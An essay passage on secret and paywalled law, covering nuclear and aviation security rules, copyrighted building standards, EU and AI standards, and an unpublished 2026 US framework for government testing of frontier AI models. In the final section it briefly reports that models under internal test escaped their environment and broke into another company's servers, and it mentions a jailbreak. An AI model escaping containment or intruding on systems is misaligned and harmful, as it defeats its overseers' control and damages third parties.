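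Thomas's complaint does not depend on publishing anything, because judges can read secret documents in private. The majority let the NRC keep the evidence from the public, but it also accepted the agency's account of that evidence without reading it, which makes the right to go to court much less valuable.

Critics could still see that the rule omitted aircraft, because its published text lists the kinds of attack. While the case was pending, the NRC issued a rule requiring applicants for new reactors to assess how their designs would cope with the impact of a large airliner. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) describes another rule that required reactors to have procedures for responding to specific aircraft threats. Crediting the lawsuit with these changes would go too far. But the published list at least let outsiders argue about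 the omission of aircraft, which they could not do for the number of attackers because it was secret.

### Airport security in the United States and Europe

Unlike nuclear rules, aviation rules affect millions of people outside the industry they regulate. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) can withhold unclassified information as Sensitive Security Information if releasing it would harm transport security. The regulations on this category are public, but the TSA's security directives to airlines and airports fall within it. Only people with a need to know may see a directive, and an airline that receives one must confirm receipt and tell the TSA how it will comply. The airline may send comments, but these do not delay when the directive takes effect.

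John Gilmore, a technology entrepreneur, challenged one of these rules after trying to fly from California to Washington on 4 July 2002. He refused to show identification, and staff at two airlines gave him different accounts of the requirement. One airline offered a more thorough search instead, which he declined. The government would not show him the rule and at first would not even confirm that a written one existed.

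In *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006), the Ninth Circuit read the directive in private and upheld it. The judges found that it let passengers choose between showing identification and undergoing a closer search. Airline staff had told Gilmore about the policy and how to comply with it, and the court considered that adequate notice even though he had never seen the text. It added that the policy carried no criminal penalty and that nobody has a constitutional right to a particular means of travel. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

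A passenger's only notice of a rule can therefore be an airline employee's summary. That is often enough to comply, but it is a poor basis for an objection, because passengers cannot point to the rule's text if the employee gets it wrong. In Gilmore's case, only the judges could compare what staff had told him with what the directive required.

Congress has since loosened the secrecy a little. A 2006 law allows people suing in a federal district court to see Sensitive Security Information if they show a substantial need for it and pass a background check, unless the risk is too great. A later law bars officials from using the category to hide violations of law or to avoid embarrassment. The identification duty is now public. In 2008 the TSA announced that it would turn away passengers who refused to identify themselves, and since May 2025 it has required adults on domestic flights to show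 a licence that meets federal standards or another accepted document, such as a passport. Security directives and detailed screening procedures remain restricted.

The European Court of Justice dealt with a similar dispute differently. In September 2005, security staff at Vienna airport stopped Gottfried Heinrich, who had tennis rackets in his hand luggage. He boarded anyway, and staff ordered him off the aircraft. A European regulation prohibited certain articles in the cabin, but the European Commission had kept the annex listing them secret. The preamble to an amending regulation had called for a public list.

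In *Heinrich* (C-345/06, March 2009), the court held that the unpublished annex could not impose obligations on individuals. People must be able to find out exactly what the law requires of them, which for a regulation of this kind means publication in the EU's Official Journal.

Heinrich might well have lost under the test in *Gilmore*, since staff had told him that the rackets could not go in the cabin. It was enough for the American judges that Gilmore knew what to do, whereas the European judges required that Heinrich be able to look up the rule. The European test protects passengers better because it does not depend on what an employee happens to tell them. It is also stricter on the authorities, because the court's reasoning covered companies as well as people, and delivering a regulation privately would not make up for failing to publish it.

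The EU has nevertheless kept some of its aviation rules secret. The Commission replaced the disputed regulation with a published one in 2008, before the judgment. After further replacements, it adopted an implementing regulation in 2015 that lists the articles passengers may not carry, so passengers can read the duties that apply to them. Details that would help an attacker are in an unpublished decision addressed to the member states, whose authorities tell airports and airlines what they need to know.

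### The pipeline directives

In May 2021 criminals attacked the computer systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and drivers queued for petrol. The TSA, which is also responsible for pipeline security, had until then relied on voluntary guidelines. Later that month it issued a directive requiring operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to the government within 12 hours and to name a cybersecurity coordinator available to officials at all times.

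The TSA issued a second directive in July 2021 and restricted it as Sensitive Security Information. The agency announced the directive and summarised its main duties, but kept the required measures secret. Operators had to take specific measures against ransomware and other known threats, write a plan for recovering from an attack, and review the design of their systems. The TSA used an emergency power that let it skip public consultation, but a board of senior officials from several departments had to ratify the directive for it to stay in force beyond 90 days.

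Operators could read the directive and disliked much of it. They complained that the TSA had consulted them too little, set deadlines that were too short, and prescribed measures suited to office computers, such as rapid software updates and frequent password changes, without enough thought for the equipment that runs a pipeline. Updating that equipment can mean taking it out of service. The TSA had told companies privately what to do, but that did not make its instructions practical, and the secrecy made it harder to bring in outside engineers who might have found the problems earlier.

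In July 2022 the TSA largely rewrote the directive and reissued it publicly. The new version set results that operators had to achieve instead of listing measures. Operators had to separate their office networks from the systems that control the pipeline, so that an attack on one would not stop the other. They also had to control access, watch continuously for intrusions and deal with unpatched software. Each operator had to submit a plan for doing this to the TSA. Once the agency approved a plan, its inspectors would hold the operator to it, but the plan remained confidential.

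Once the rule was published, people outside the companies, such as equipment suppliers, insurers and independent security researchers, could read and criticise it. Attackers learned little from it, because a requirement to separate two networks does not reveal how a particular company has separated them. The sensitive details moved from the general rule to each operator's plan.

It is hard to say how much publication itself improved compliance, because the TSA also changed the directive's content when it made it public, giving operators flexibility they had asked for. But the episode weakens the original case for restriction, because the TSA put a version of the same duties on its website a year later and renewed the published directive in 2023 and 2024. In November 2024 it proposed a permanent regulation for pipelines and railways and invited public comment.

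### What the regimes share, and whom they fail

These rules bind companies even though their details are secret. Plants hire the required guards, operators submit the required plans, and American courts have upheld both the reactor rule and the identification rule. Successful attacks on reactors are too rare to show whether the rules prevent them, so the mock attacks are important evidence.

In the parts of these regimes that have worked best, the public knows the duty even where it cannot read the details. Lyman could criticise the plan to drop the minimum of ten armed responders because that number was in a published regulation. Outsiders still cannot say whether ten is enough, because they do not know how many attackers the guards must stop. The companies also know who regulates them. They can ask the regulator what a rule means, and its inspectors visit the site. They can go to court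 if they think it has exceeded its powers, and an airline or pipeline operator normally has 60 days to challenge a TSA order. Judges can read the order in private, as they did in *Gilmore*.

Passengers are worse off than airlines because they must obey rules on the spot that they cannot look up. In October 2004 Helen Chenoweth-Hage, a former member of Congress, asked staff at Boise airport to show her the regulation that authorised an additional search. They told her she could not see it, and she did not fly. An airline unsure about the same rule could have checked its own copy and called the TSA.

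People who live near a reactor bear the risk if the secret threshold is too low, but the NRC does not think this gives them a need to know it. State governments may get access, as New Jersey and Illinois did when they saw the draft documents after obtaining clearance. This gives residents some protection because state officials answer to them, but those officials cannot tell voters what they read or explain any concerns they have about it.

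Secret rules slow down newcomers. A company designing a reactor needs to know early how strong an attack the building must withstand, because moving a wall on a drawing is much cheaper than moving it later. But it cannot see the details until it has had its staff vetted and set up a system for protecting the information, both of which an established operator did years ago. The regulator at least knows who the newcomers are, since nobody can open a nuclear plant or an airline without applying for a licence. An AI start-up can train a model without applying to anyone, so a regulator that notified companies of its rules privately would first have to find them.

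## Standards the law refers to but readers must buy

Some rules are non-public only because they cost money. For example, publishers want people to read the technical standards that a building code relies on, and they sell them to anyone without requiring a background check or a reason.

### How a private text becomes law

ASTM's standard A252 covers steel pipes that builders drive into the ground to support foundations. ASTM developed the standard through rounds of voting and peer review, and sells copies. Philadelphia adopted the 2018 edition of the International Building Code, a model code that requires builders to use pipes that meet A252's material requirements. A builder in Philadelphia who uses pipes that don't meet those requirements breaks the law, but the city's code doesn't include the text of A252.

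Lawyers call this indirect incorporation by reference, because the law names the model code and the model code names the standard. In direct incorporation, the law names the standard itself. Under indirect incorporation, readers must open a second privately owned document, the model code, to find out which standards apply to them.

Governments like incorporating private standards into law because they get expert rules without paying anyone to write them. More than 23,000 sections of federal regulations do this, according to the findings in the U.S. Senate's *Pro Codes Act of 2026*, a bill to protect the copyright in such standards. The people who buy the standards pay instead. ASTM, for example, earns about 70 per cent of its revenue from selling them.

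A federal agency that wants to incorporate a standard needs approval from the Director of the Federal Register. The statute, as reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), then treats the material as published in the Federal Register if it is "reasonably available to the class of persons affected". This goes further than the notice provision for unpublished security rules, because an incorporated standard counts as published even to people who have never seen it.

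Under the regulation in eCFR's *How does an agency request approval?* (2014), the agency must summarise the standard when it issues the rule, explain how interested parties can obtain the standard, and file a copy with the Office of the Federal Register. The standard must also be "usable" by those affected, according to Counsel Stack's *1 CFR § 51.7* (2022). None of these provisions caps the price.

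In 2012 the Office of the Federal Register invited comments on a petition to approve only standards that anyone could read online for free. It refused the petition and gave its reasons in *Incorporation by Reference* (2014). It said that no statute gave it that power, and that a free-access rule might force agencies to write their own standards, although Congress had told them to use private ones where they could. It also said it could not enforce the rule, because only the agency that issues a regulation can amend it. If a publisher took a standard offline, the office could only add a note saying so.

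One commenter replied that the country could avoid the evils of "secret law" only if all incorporated material were free. Another pointed out that reasonable availability is the only test in the statute, so it should come before the convenience of agencies. That objection is hard to answer. The office left agencies to decide what is reasonable, and an agency that has already chosen a standard is unlikely to decide that it is not reasonably available.

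Commenters also disagreed about who counts as "affected", with some wanting the term to cover everyone with a stake in the standard. The office declined to define it, but suggested that it could mean only those who must comply directly. On that reading, a builder would have a right to reasonable access to the rules on foundations, but a family living in the building would not.

### Copyright in the law

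In 1997 Peter Veeck, who ran a non-commercial website about north Texas, decided to post the building codes of two small towns, Anna and Savoy. He tried to inspect several towns' copies but could not easily find them. He then bought the text for $72 from its author, the Southern Building Code Congress International, and put it online despite a licence that forbade copying. The organisation demanded that he stop.

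The full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for Veeck. The organisation had argued that private authors, unlike judges and legislators, need the income from copyright, and that a copy in a public office was enough access. Writing for the majority in *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International, Inc*, Judge Jones (2002) rejected both arguments. The majority reasoned that lawmakers act for the public, so the public is the final author of the law, whoever drafted it. It added that citizens may want to copy the law for reasons other than obeying it, such as influencing future legislation, educating a neighbourhood association or "simply to amuse".

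Under this ruling, anyone may copy the text as the building code of Anna, but it remains under copyright as the organisation's model code. Jones also limited the decision to towns that had enacted a whole model code, and left aside laws that only refer to an outside standard. A split panel of the same court later ruled for a publisher that had reproduced Canadian codes. According to Law360's *Code Publisher Seeks Rehearing After 5th Circuit Finds Codes Uncopyrightable* (2024), the codes' developer objected that the panel had wrongly treated them as law in Canada.

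The Supreme Court took up a related question in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020). Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that posts legal materials online, had copied Georgia's official annotated code. The statutes were free, but the version with notes on court decisions cost about $400 from the publisher LexisNexis. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a five-justice majority that officials with power to make or interpret the law cannot claim copyright in what they write as part of their duties. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, highlighted his statement that "no one can own the law" and his refusal to leave people who cannot pay with an "economy class" version.

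The rule depends on who wrote the text, so it does not fully settle the question of paywalled standards. The Court treated the body that wrote Georgia's annotations as part of the legislature. ASTM's committees are not part of any legislature, so standards bodies also rely on the Georgia case, arguing that a private work does not become the government's because a law later mentions it. The court in *Veeck* had instead considered what the text became after enactment, and the Supreme Court did not say which approach should govern standards.

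In a case about standards themselves, the D.C. Circuit avoided that choice by relying on fair use, a defence that permits some copying of copyrighted works. ASTM and two other standards bodies had sued Public.Resource.Org for posting hundreds of standards, and won in the trial court. The appeals court reversed in 2018. According to Justia's summary, *American Society for Testing v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc* (2018), it wanted a fuller record of what each standard was, how the law had incorporated it and how much the defendant had copied. Judge Gregory Katsas would have gone further, writing in a passage quoted by EFF that access to the law "cannot be conditioned on the consent of a private party".

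When the case came back in 2023, the D.C. Circuit held that Public.Resource.Org could post 184 standards that federal or other law had directly incorporated. The defendant published them to tell people what the law was, a different purpose from the standards bodies' aim of spreading good engineering practice. The case was easy to distinguish because the defendant made no profit and the laws named the standards directly.

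### *ASTM v. UpCodes*

Neither was true of UpCodes, a for-profit company that runs a searchable library of building codes. In April 2024 it began posting ten ASTM standards on steel and aluminium, including A252, without a licence. ASTM asked a federal court in Pennsylvania for a preliminary injunction, an order to take the standards down while the lawsuit continued. The court refused, and on 7 April 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for the region, upheld the refusal. Writing for the court, Restrepo considered the four fair use factors listed in US copyright law.

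The purpose of the copying favoured UpCodes, even though the company had not changed the text. UpCodes displayed the versions that the 2018 building code had adopted, because those were the law, and added any local amendments. ASTM had since updated nine of the ten standards, so an engineer looking for current best practice would have little use for the old versions. The company's commercial interest counted for less, since anyone with a free account could read the standards and customers paid for tools such as bookmarks and AI features. The judges accepted that free standards probably bring in some paying customers, but the evidence did not show how many.

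The next factor, the nature of the work, also favoured UpCodes, because copyright protects factual writing, including technical standards, less strongly than fiction. The judges added that incorporation into law moved the standards still further from the core of what copyright protects. ASTM had not explained why indirect incorporation should make a difference.

UpCodes had copied each standard in full, which would normally count against it. But the building code required pipes to meet the material requirements of A252 without saying which passages contained them, so a reader needed the whole document, including "non-mandatory" parts such as notes and appendices. Under the mandatory text of A252, a pipe's wall may be at most 12.5 per cent thinner than its nominal thickness, so a nominal 10-millimetre wall must be at least 8.75 millimetres thick. A non-mandatory table in the appendix lists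 the minimum for various sizes, and Restrepo thought that people who use the standard would naturally consult it. He did not, however, give UpCodes permission to copy every document that a code happens to mention; how much of a standard becomes law depends on the wording of the reference.

The judges treated the fourth factor, the effect on the market, as inconclusive. A free copy can replace a paid one, and ASTM showed that some of its subscribers had looked at the standards on UpCodes. It did not show that any had cancelled, or how much of its sales revenue came from standards in force as law. Sales of the individual documents had already fallen significantly once ASTM issued newer versions. The judges weighed the possible loss against the benefit of access for residents, building officials, journalists and people who want to change the code. ASTM said it would give a standard to anyone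 who could not afford one, but the judges found the process opaque and saw no evidence that anyone had used it to obtain these ten.

The ruling is a forecast of who will probably win, so the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) lists the outcome as a preliminary finding. ASTM can still go to trial with better sales figures. Its best chance may be a subscription package of more than 2,300 standards used in building codes, which does much the same job as UpCodes if it includes the legally binding versions and arranges them by code. But the evidence was mixed. One document described the package as containing the latest versions, and another said basic online subscribers could see only active standards. Some paying customers may therefore have been unable to read the version the law required them to follow.

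Even a final victory for UpCodes would protect only those who copy standards. It would not require ASTM to make its own texts free to read or Philadelphia to print them. A standard would stay behind the paywall unless a volunteer or start-up chose to post it, and there might be no one willing to post a specialised standard for AI auditors.

### The standards bodies' reply and the Pro Codes Act

Writing standards costs money. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) maintains more than 300 standards, including the National Electrical Code, through more than 250 committees. Its president told a House subcommittee that committee members are unpaid but that the association pays for technical staff, editors and hundreds of meetings a year (Pauley, 2026, *Statement of Jim Pauley*). It takes no money from the industries its standards affect. If those industries paid instead, he argued, the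 companies with the most to gain from a weak standard would be funding it.

The best argument for the paywall is that selling the text gives a standards body an income that does not depend on pleasing any one company. This applies to AI at least as well as to electrical wiring standards. Few people outside the AI industry understand how to test a frontier model, and a standards body that depended on developers' donations would find it awkward to set a demanding threshold. Sales income doesn't guarantee independence, because developers can still supply many of the volunteers who write the text.

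Pauley also called the complaint about access a "manufactured crisis". NFPA lets anyone read its incorporated standards online for free, and professionals who want their own copy pay less than $170, even for the 900-page electrical code. Free reading weakens the complaint against NFPA, but it also weakens the claim that a publisher must charge every reader to survive, since NFPA evidently still sells enough copies to professionals.

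The Pro Codes Act would make NFPA's practice a condition of keeping copyright. A standards body would keep its rights in an incorporated standard if it put the incorporated text online for free, with a searchable table of contents and index, within a reasonable time of learning about the incorporation. The body could require readers to open an account. Anyone who claimed that the body had not met these conditions would have to prove it.

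Some standards bodies oppose the bill. Delli Venneri (2026), in *Written Testimony of John Delli Venneri*, spoke for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, whose standards cover boilers, pipelines and nuclear equipment. He said the bill suits organisations that write codes to become law, while his members write for industry and cannot stop a government from citing their work. By citing a valuable standard, one local official could force the society to choose between giving it away and losing its copyright. He suggested this might be an unconstitutional taking of private property without compensation.

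The objection about control is fair. A government could meet it by paying for public access to any standard it incorporates into law, but the bill does not provide for that. The bill also does not change fair use. The UpCodes decision assumed that ASTM's copyright was valid, so a law confirming the copyright would not by itself overturn the decision. But if everyone could already read a standard on its publisher's website, a court might see less public benefit in letting someone else copy it.

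Congress has considered the idea for several years. In July 2024, an earlier version narrowly missed the two-thirds majority it needed to pass the House under a fast-track procedure, according to the Congressional Record's *Protecting and Enhancing Public Access to Codes Act*. Four senators from both parties introduced the current Senate bill in March 2026. PolicyRisk's *Pro Codes Act of 2026* (2026) lists that bill only as introduced, and PolicySoup's *Pro Codes Act* (2025) lists the June 2025 House version as in committee.

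### European courts on harmonised standards

An EU product law typically sets broad requirements, such as that a toy must be safe, and the European Commission asks private standards bodies, mainly CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC, to work out the detail. The finished text becomes a harmonised standard when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and a manufacturer that follows it is then presumed to comply with the law. The national members of CEN and CENELEC sell the text.

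Harmonised standards are formally voluntary, because a manufacturer can prove compliance in another way. The European Court of Justice nevertheless decided in *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016) that they are part of EU law. James Elliott had built a youth centre in Dublin whose floors cracked because the crushed stone beneath them contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The dispute with the supplier depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. The court held that it could interpret the standard, because the Commission requests and supervises harmonised standards and gives them legal effect by citing them.

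*Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20, 2022) raised the question of whether standards that are law can bind people who have not bought them. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking challenged the way manufacturers measured tar and nicotine. An EU directive required them to use methods from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Cigarette filters have tiny holes that let in air during the test, but smokers' fingers and lips cover many of them, so the foundation argued that smokers inhale more than the test records.

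The court held that the ISO methods could not bind the public in general, because the Official Journal had never printed them, but could bind cigarette companies that had access to the official text. *Heinrich*, the case about the secret list of items banned from aircraft cabins, was stricter on the authorities because it treated publication as essential. The court's distinction fits the usual situation with a paywalled standard, where the regulated company has bought the text and the people the standard protects have not. It also helped the foundation somewhat, because a standard that did not bind the foundation could not settle its complaint about the measurements.

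In 2018, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, an Irish group, asked the Commission for the texts of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on testing for the release of nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower EU court agreed. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overruled both (C-588/21 P). It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to learn what the law requires and check that products meet it.

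That judgment strengthens people's claim to a harmonised standard when they request it from the Commission. The court did not decide whether harmonised standards can be copyrighted, and it did not order the Commission to put them all online. CEN and CENELEC still assert their rights and sell standards through their members. ISO and its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), went to the EU's General Court in late 2024 to challenge the Commission's release of standards containing their material. The Commission has been preparing to revise the 2012 regulation that governs European standardisation.

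### Standards for AI

The EU's AI Act uses the same method. Under Article 40, a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, is presumed to comply with the Act's requirements if it follows harmonised standards that cover them. The article also covers general-purpose models, although their developers can rely on a code of practice that is free to read until a harmonised standard is published.

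In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The committees missed the April 2025 deadline, and the first public consultation on a draft, covering quality management, began in October 2025. The Commission then gave the missing standards as a reason for delaying the duties. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

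The delay gives companies more time, but it also shows how much of the law is in documents that legislators did not write. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and companies look to the standards for what might satisfy it. Several national standards bodies let the public read drafts for free during consultation but charge for the final version, so a campaigner may be able to read the proposed standard but not the adopted one.

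American states more often refer to ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage AI, for instance by assigning responsibility, assessing risks and auditing itself, but it does not set a level of capability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

State laws give it different degrees of weight:

- Montana's 2025 "right to compute" law requires operators that let AI control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy. They must consider ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or another recognised framework.
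- A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers a defence to companies that find their own violations through an internal review, if they substantially comply with a NIST profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify, although the law does not name it.
- Colorado's 2024 AI Act did name it. The Act offered a defence to companies that found and fixed their own violations while following NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The legislature postponed the Act before it took effect, and lawmakers then moved to replace it, so no company should rely on the original wording.

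These laws rarely force a company to buy a standard, because they usually also accept NIST's framework, which is free. But the company chooses which framework to follow, and a resident who wants to check a company that chose ISO/IEC 42001 cannot use NIST's framework instead.

### What a developer and a citizen would pay

Suppose a ten-person company in Texas chooses ISO/IEC 42001. ISO has sold the standard for about 200 Swiss francs and a companion guide on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, for about 130. The definitions are in a third document, ISO/IEC 22989, which ISO provides for free. An ordinary licence covers one user. If three employees need the main standard and one needs the guide, the company pays about 3 × 200 + 130 = 730 francs, which is small compared with the salaries of the employees who read them or the fee for an outside audit.

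A citizen who wants to check the company's claims needs one copy of each, which costs 330 francs in total. The company can treat its purchase as a business expense and may gain a legal defence from it, whereas the citizen gets neither benefit. The citizen also cannot tell before buying whether the text will help, because ISO shows the introduction, scope and definitions online but puts the requirements in the part it sells.

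Buying a standard may not tell a reader much about a particular company. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to draw up a "statement of applicability", which lists the safeguards it has adopted and justifies any it has left out. The organisation does not have to publish the statement. A citizen who pays 330 francs for the standard would learn that the statement is required, but could still not know whether the company tests its model for bias.

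The European bill could be larger. If each of the ten subjects in the Commission's request were covered by one €100 standard, a full set would cost €1,000, plus any further standards they refer to. The number of standards and the price are both assumptions, because a subject may need several documents and each national body sets its own prices. Estonia's, for example, sells many European standards in English for far less than its German or British counterparts, which makes it popular with engineers elsewhere. A citizen could also ask the Commission for a harmonised standard under the 2024 judgment, but would have to wait for an answer.

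### How a paywall differs from secrecy

Someone who buys a standard may discuss its contents, unlike an airline employee who reads a security directive. Copyright protects the wording of A252, but not the fact that a pipe's wall may be up to 12.5 per cent thinner than specified, so a journalist can report that figure and a rival manufacturer can call it too lax. One buyer can therefore inform thousands of people who never pay, and a newspaper or university library can afford the price even if most of its readers cannot.

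A standard behind a paywall is also easier to make public than a classified threshold. Publishers charge for standards because they need the money, so a government could pay them to make any standard incorporated into law free to read. Payment would not make a classified threshold public, because the officials who withhold it believe that publishing it would help an attacker.

For someone who has not paid, though, the two can feel alike. A tenant with cracked walls cannot look up the rule on foundations any more easily than Gilmore could look up the rule on identification. In both cases, the people who must comply usually have the text but the people it protects usually don't, and someone other than the legislature sets the terms of access. The Reporters Committee's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* describes how the committee and 11 media organisations had already supported Public.Resource.Org in 2022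 in its effort to let the public read incorporated standards for free.

A paywall also gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker can pay 200 francs as easily as an auditor can. A standards body could safely include the duty, the threshold and the general test method in a commercial standard for frontier models, but not test questions about growing a dangerous virus. Anyone could buy those questions, including the developers whose models they were meant to test.

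## The unpublished US framework for testing frontier AI models

The White House completed the framework in the summer of 2026. It is not for sale, and officials choose who may read it. They call it voluntary and have named no law that requires anyone to follow it, so its force is harder to explain than that of a nuclear security rule or a building code.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register printed it three days later. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a review process, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department.

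Clause 3(a) makes these agencies responsible for the "classified benchmarking process" for cyber capabilities and for the threshold that defines a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, ruling on individual models, or both. Officials share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

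Under the voluntary framework in clause 3(b) of the order, developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government up to 30 days of access to it, and help officials choose the "trusted partners", the organisations that will receive it early. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may in turn come before the general release. The order does not limit the time between those two releases.

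This sequence exists because a model good at finding software flaws helps whoever gets it first. A bank or power company that can use the model before criminals can has time to repair its systems.

Under clause 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The clause does not stop officials from using powers they already have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Under section 5, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that felt forced into a review could not win in court simply by relying on clause 3(c).

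### What is classified and what is merely unpublished

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. An official told Axios that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* then reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, which left US allies and uninvited companies guessing how the policy would work.

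The order does not require publication either, so the White House could choose whether to publish the framework. It is less clear whether the threshold is classified. Axios describes it as classified, but Protect Democracy, a non-profit suing for the text, says in a court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), that the order classifies only the benchmarking method. Clause 3(a) can be read either way.

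| Part of the process | Status in August 2026 | Source of the secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and general outline | Public | None |
| Test method, presumably with its questions | Classified | The order |
| Threshold | Reportedly classified | The order, on one reading |
| Text of the framework | Unpublished | A White House decision |
| Trusted partners and how officials choose them | Unpublished | A White House decision |
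| Legal basis | Not stated | A White House decision |
| Results for each model | Shared "as appropriate" | The order leaves it to officials |

To classify a document, an authorised official must judge that its release could damage national security. Officials can decline to post an unclassified document without having to make any judgement about its release, at least until somebody requests it under FOIA.

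### What leaked in August

Officials went through the framework with invited companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those present. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google and reports that the companies had agreed to the arrangement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

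People briefed on the meetings soon described the contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source system with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", which a source of Nolan's confirmed, so a company with the text would still have to ask officials whether its model was covered.

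This definition differs from the one in the order, which refers only to cyber capabilities and does not distinguish closed models from open ones, whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer's help. The framework excludes open models and reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. A developer of open models who had read only the order could reasonably have expected a review.

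Nolan reported disagreement about who gains from the exclusion of open models. Open developers face fewer obstacles, but customers may come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The exclusion also leaves out the open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are among those that worry Washington most. This matters less than it would otherwise, because Chinese companies are very unlikely to volunteer their models to the NSA.

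The leaked rules on access are more demanding. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, detailed logs record who uses it, and the developer's employees have only limited access. Nolan took this to mean that the framework covers internal use, which many earlier proposals had ignored. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Limiting staff access for a month might reduce the risk of such incidents, although the developer would presumably still need some staff to fix whatever the government found.

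Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The government would then examine nearly the same model the public would get. But a serious flaw is expensive to fix at that stage, and the developer may already have been using the model internally for months.

### Whether a voluntary framework binds anyone

Developers had a reason to cooperate before the framework existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because US export law can treat showing technology to a foreigner as exporting it. Protect Democracy says BIS gave the company 90 minutes to comply and had never used this authority for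 a comparable purpose.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Five Democratic senators described these events in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). Officials cited an undisclosed national security concern, which they later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The company negotiated privately with the Commerce Department for 18 days. Mythos 5 returned on 26 June for a limited group of trusted partners, and BIS lifted the controls on 30 June. Both models were generally available again on 1 July.

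These controls were a compulsory order under existing law, separate from the framework. But every company at the August meeting knew what had happened to Anthropic. They would also have known that such an order is hard to challenge in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control decisions from the usual statute on court review of federal agencies. A company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that officials exceeded their powers.

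The government issued no public order when OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to vetted organisations. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company negotiated a private agreement with the government. Officials continued to work closely with OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after announcing the limits. On 21 July Google said that it had also given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

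By the time officials finished the framework, the three leading American developers had each worked with the government on a recent release. This suggests officials were writing down an existing practice more than creating a new one. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system.

That label fits Anthropic's experience better than Google's. None of these accounts describes an official threatening a company with export controls for declining a review, and developers have their own reasons to take part. A government test may catch a flaw they missed, and a company whose models have just broken into someone else's servers may welcome an outside check. The clearest evidence of compulsion would be what happened to a developer that refused a review and released a covered model anyway. Outsiders could not recognise such a case, because they do not know which models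 are covered.

Anthropic's other disputes with the government have had mixed results in court. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge found several government actions against the company "illegal and baseless", including the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. In September, a divided appeals panel ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither ruling concerned the framework, but a company deciding whether to refuse a review could not count on winning in court later.

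If the government made the framework legally binding, it might be able to enforce the unpublished text against companies that had already read it, under the notice rule that covers secret security directives. It could not enforce the text against a developer that had never received a copy.

### The case for keeping it private

The administration has defended the order more fully than the framework's secrecy. In a statement quoted by PBS, the White House said that the process lets developers voluntarily share their most capable cyber models so that the government can secure critical infrastructure. It added, "we are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", because that would chill free speech and innovation. On this view, the framework is closer to meeting arrangements than to a regulation, and the public has less need to read it because nobody loses a right by ignoring it.

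Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that the White House did not reply when asked why the framework was private. One possible reason is security, since the text apparently covers how the government stores unreleased models and who may handle them, and those details could help someone steal a model. Developers may also speak more openly about weaknesses in their products if the terms of those discussions stay confidential. These reasons support withholding the storage arrangements and what companies disclose during a review, but they are much weaker grounds for withholding the definition of a covered model, the steps of the review or the way a company can object to a decision.

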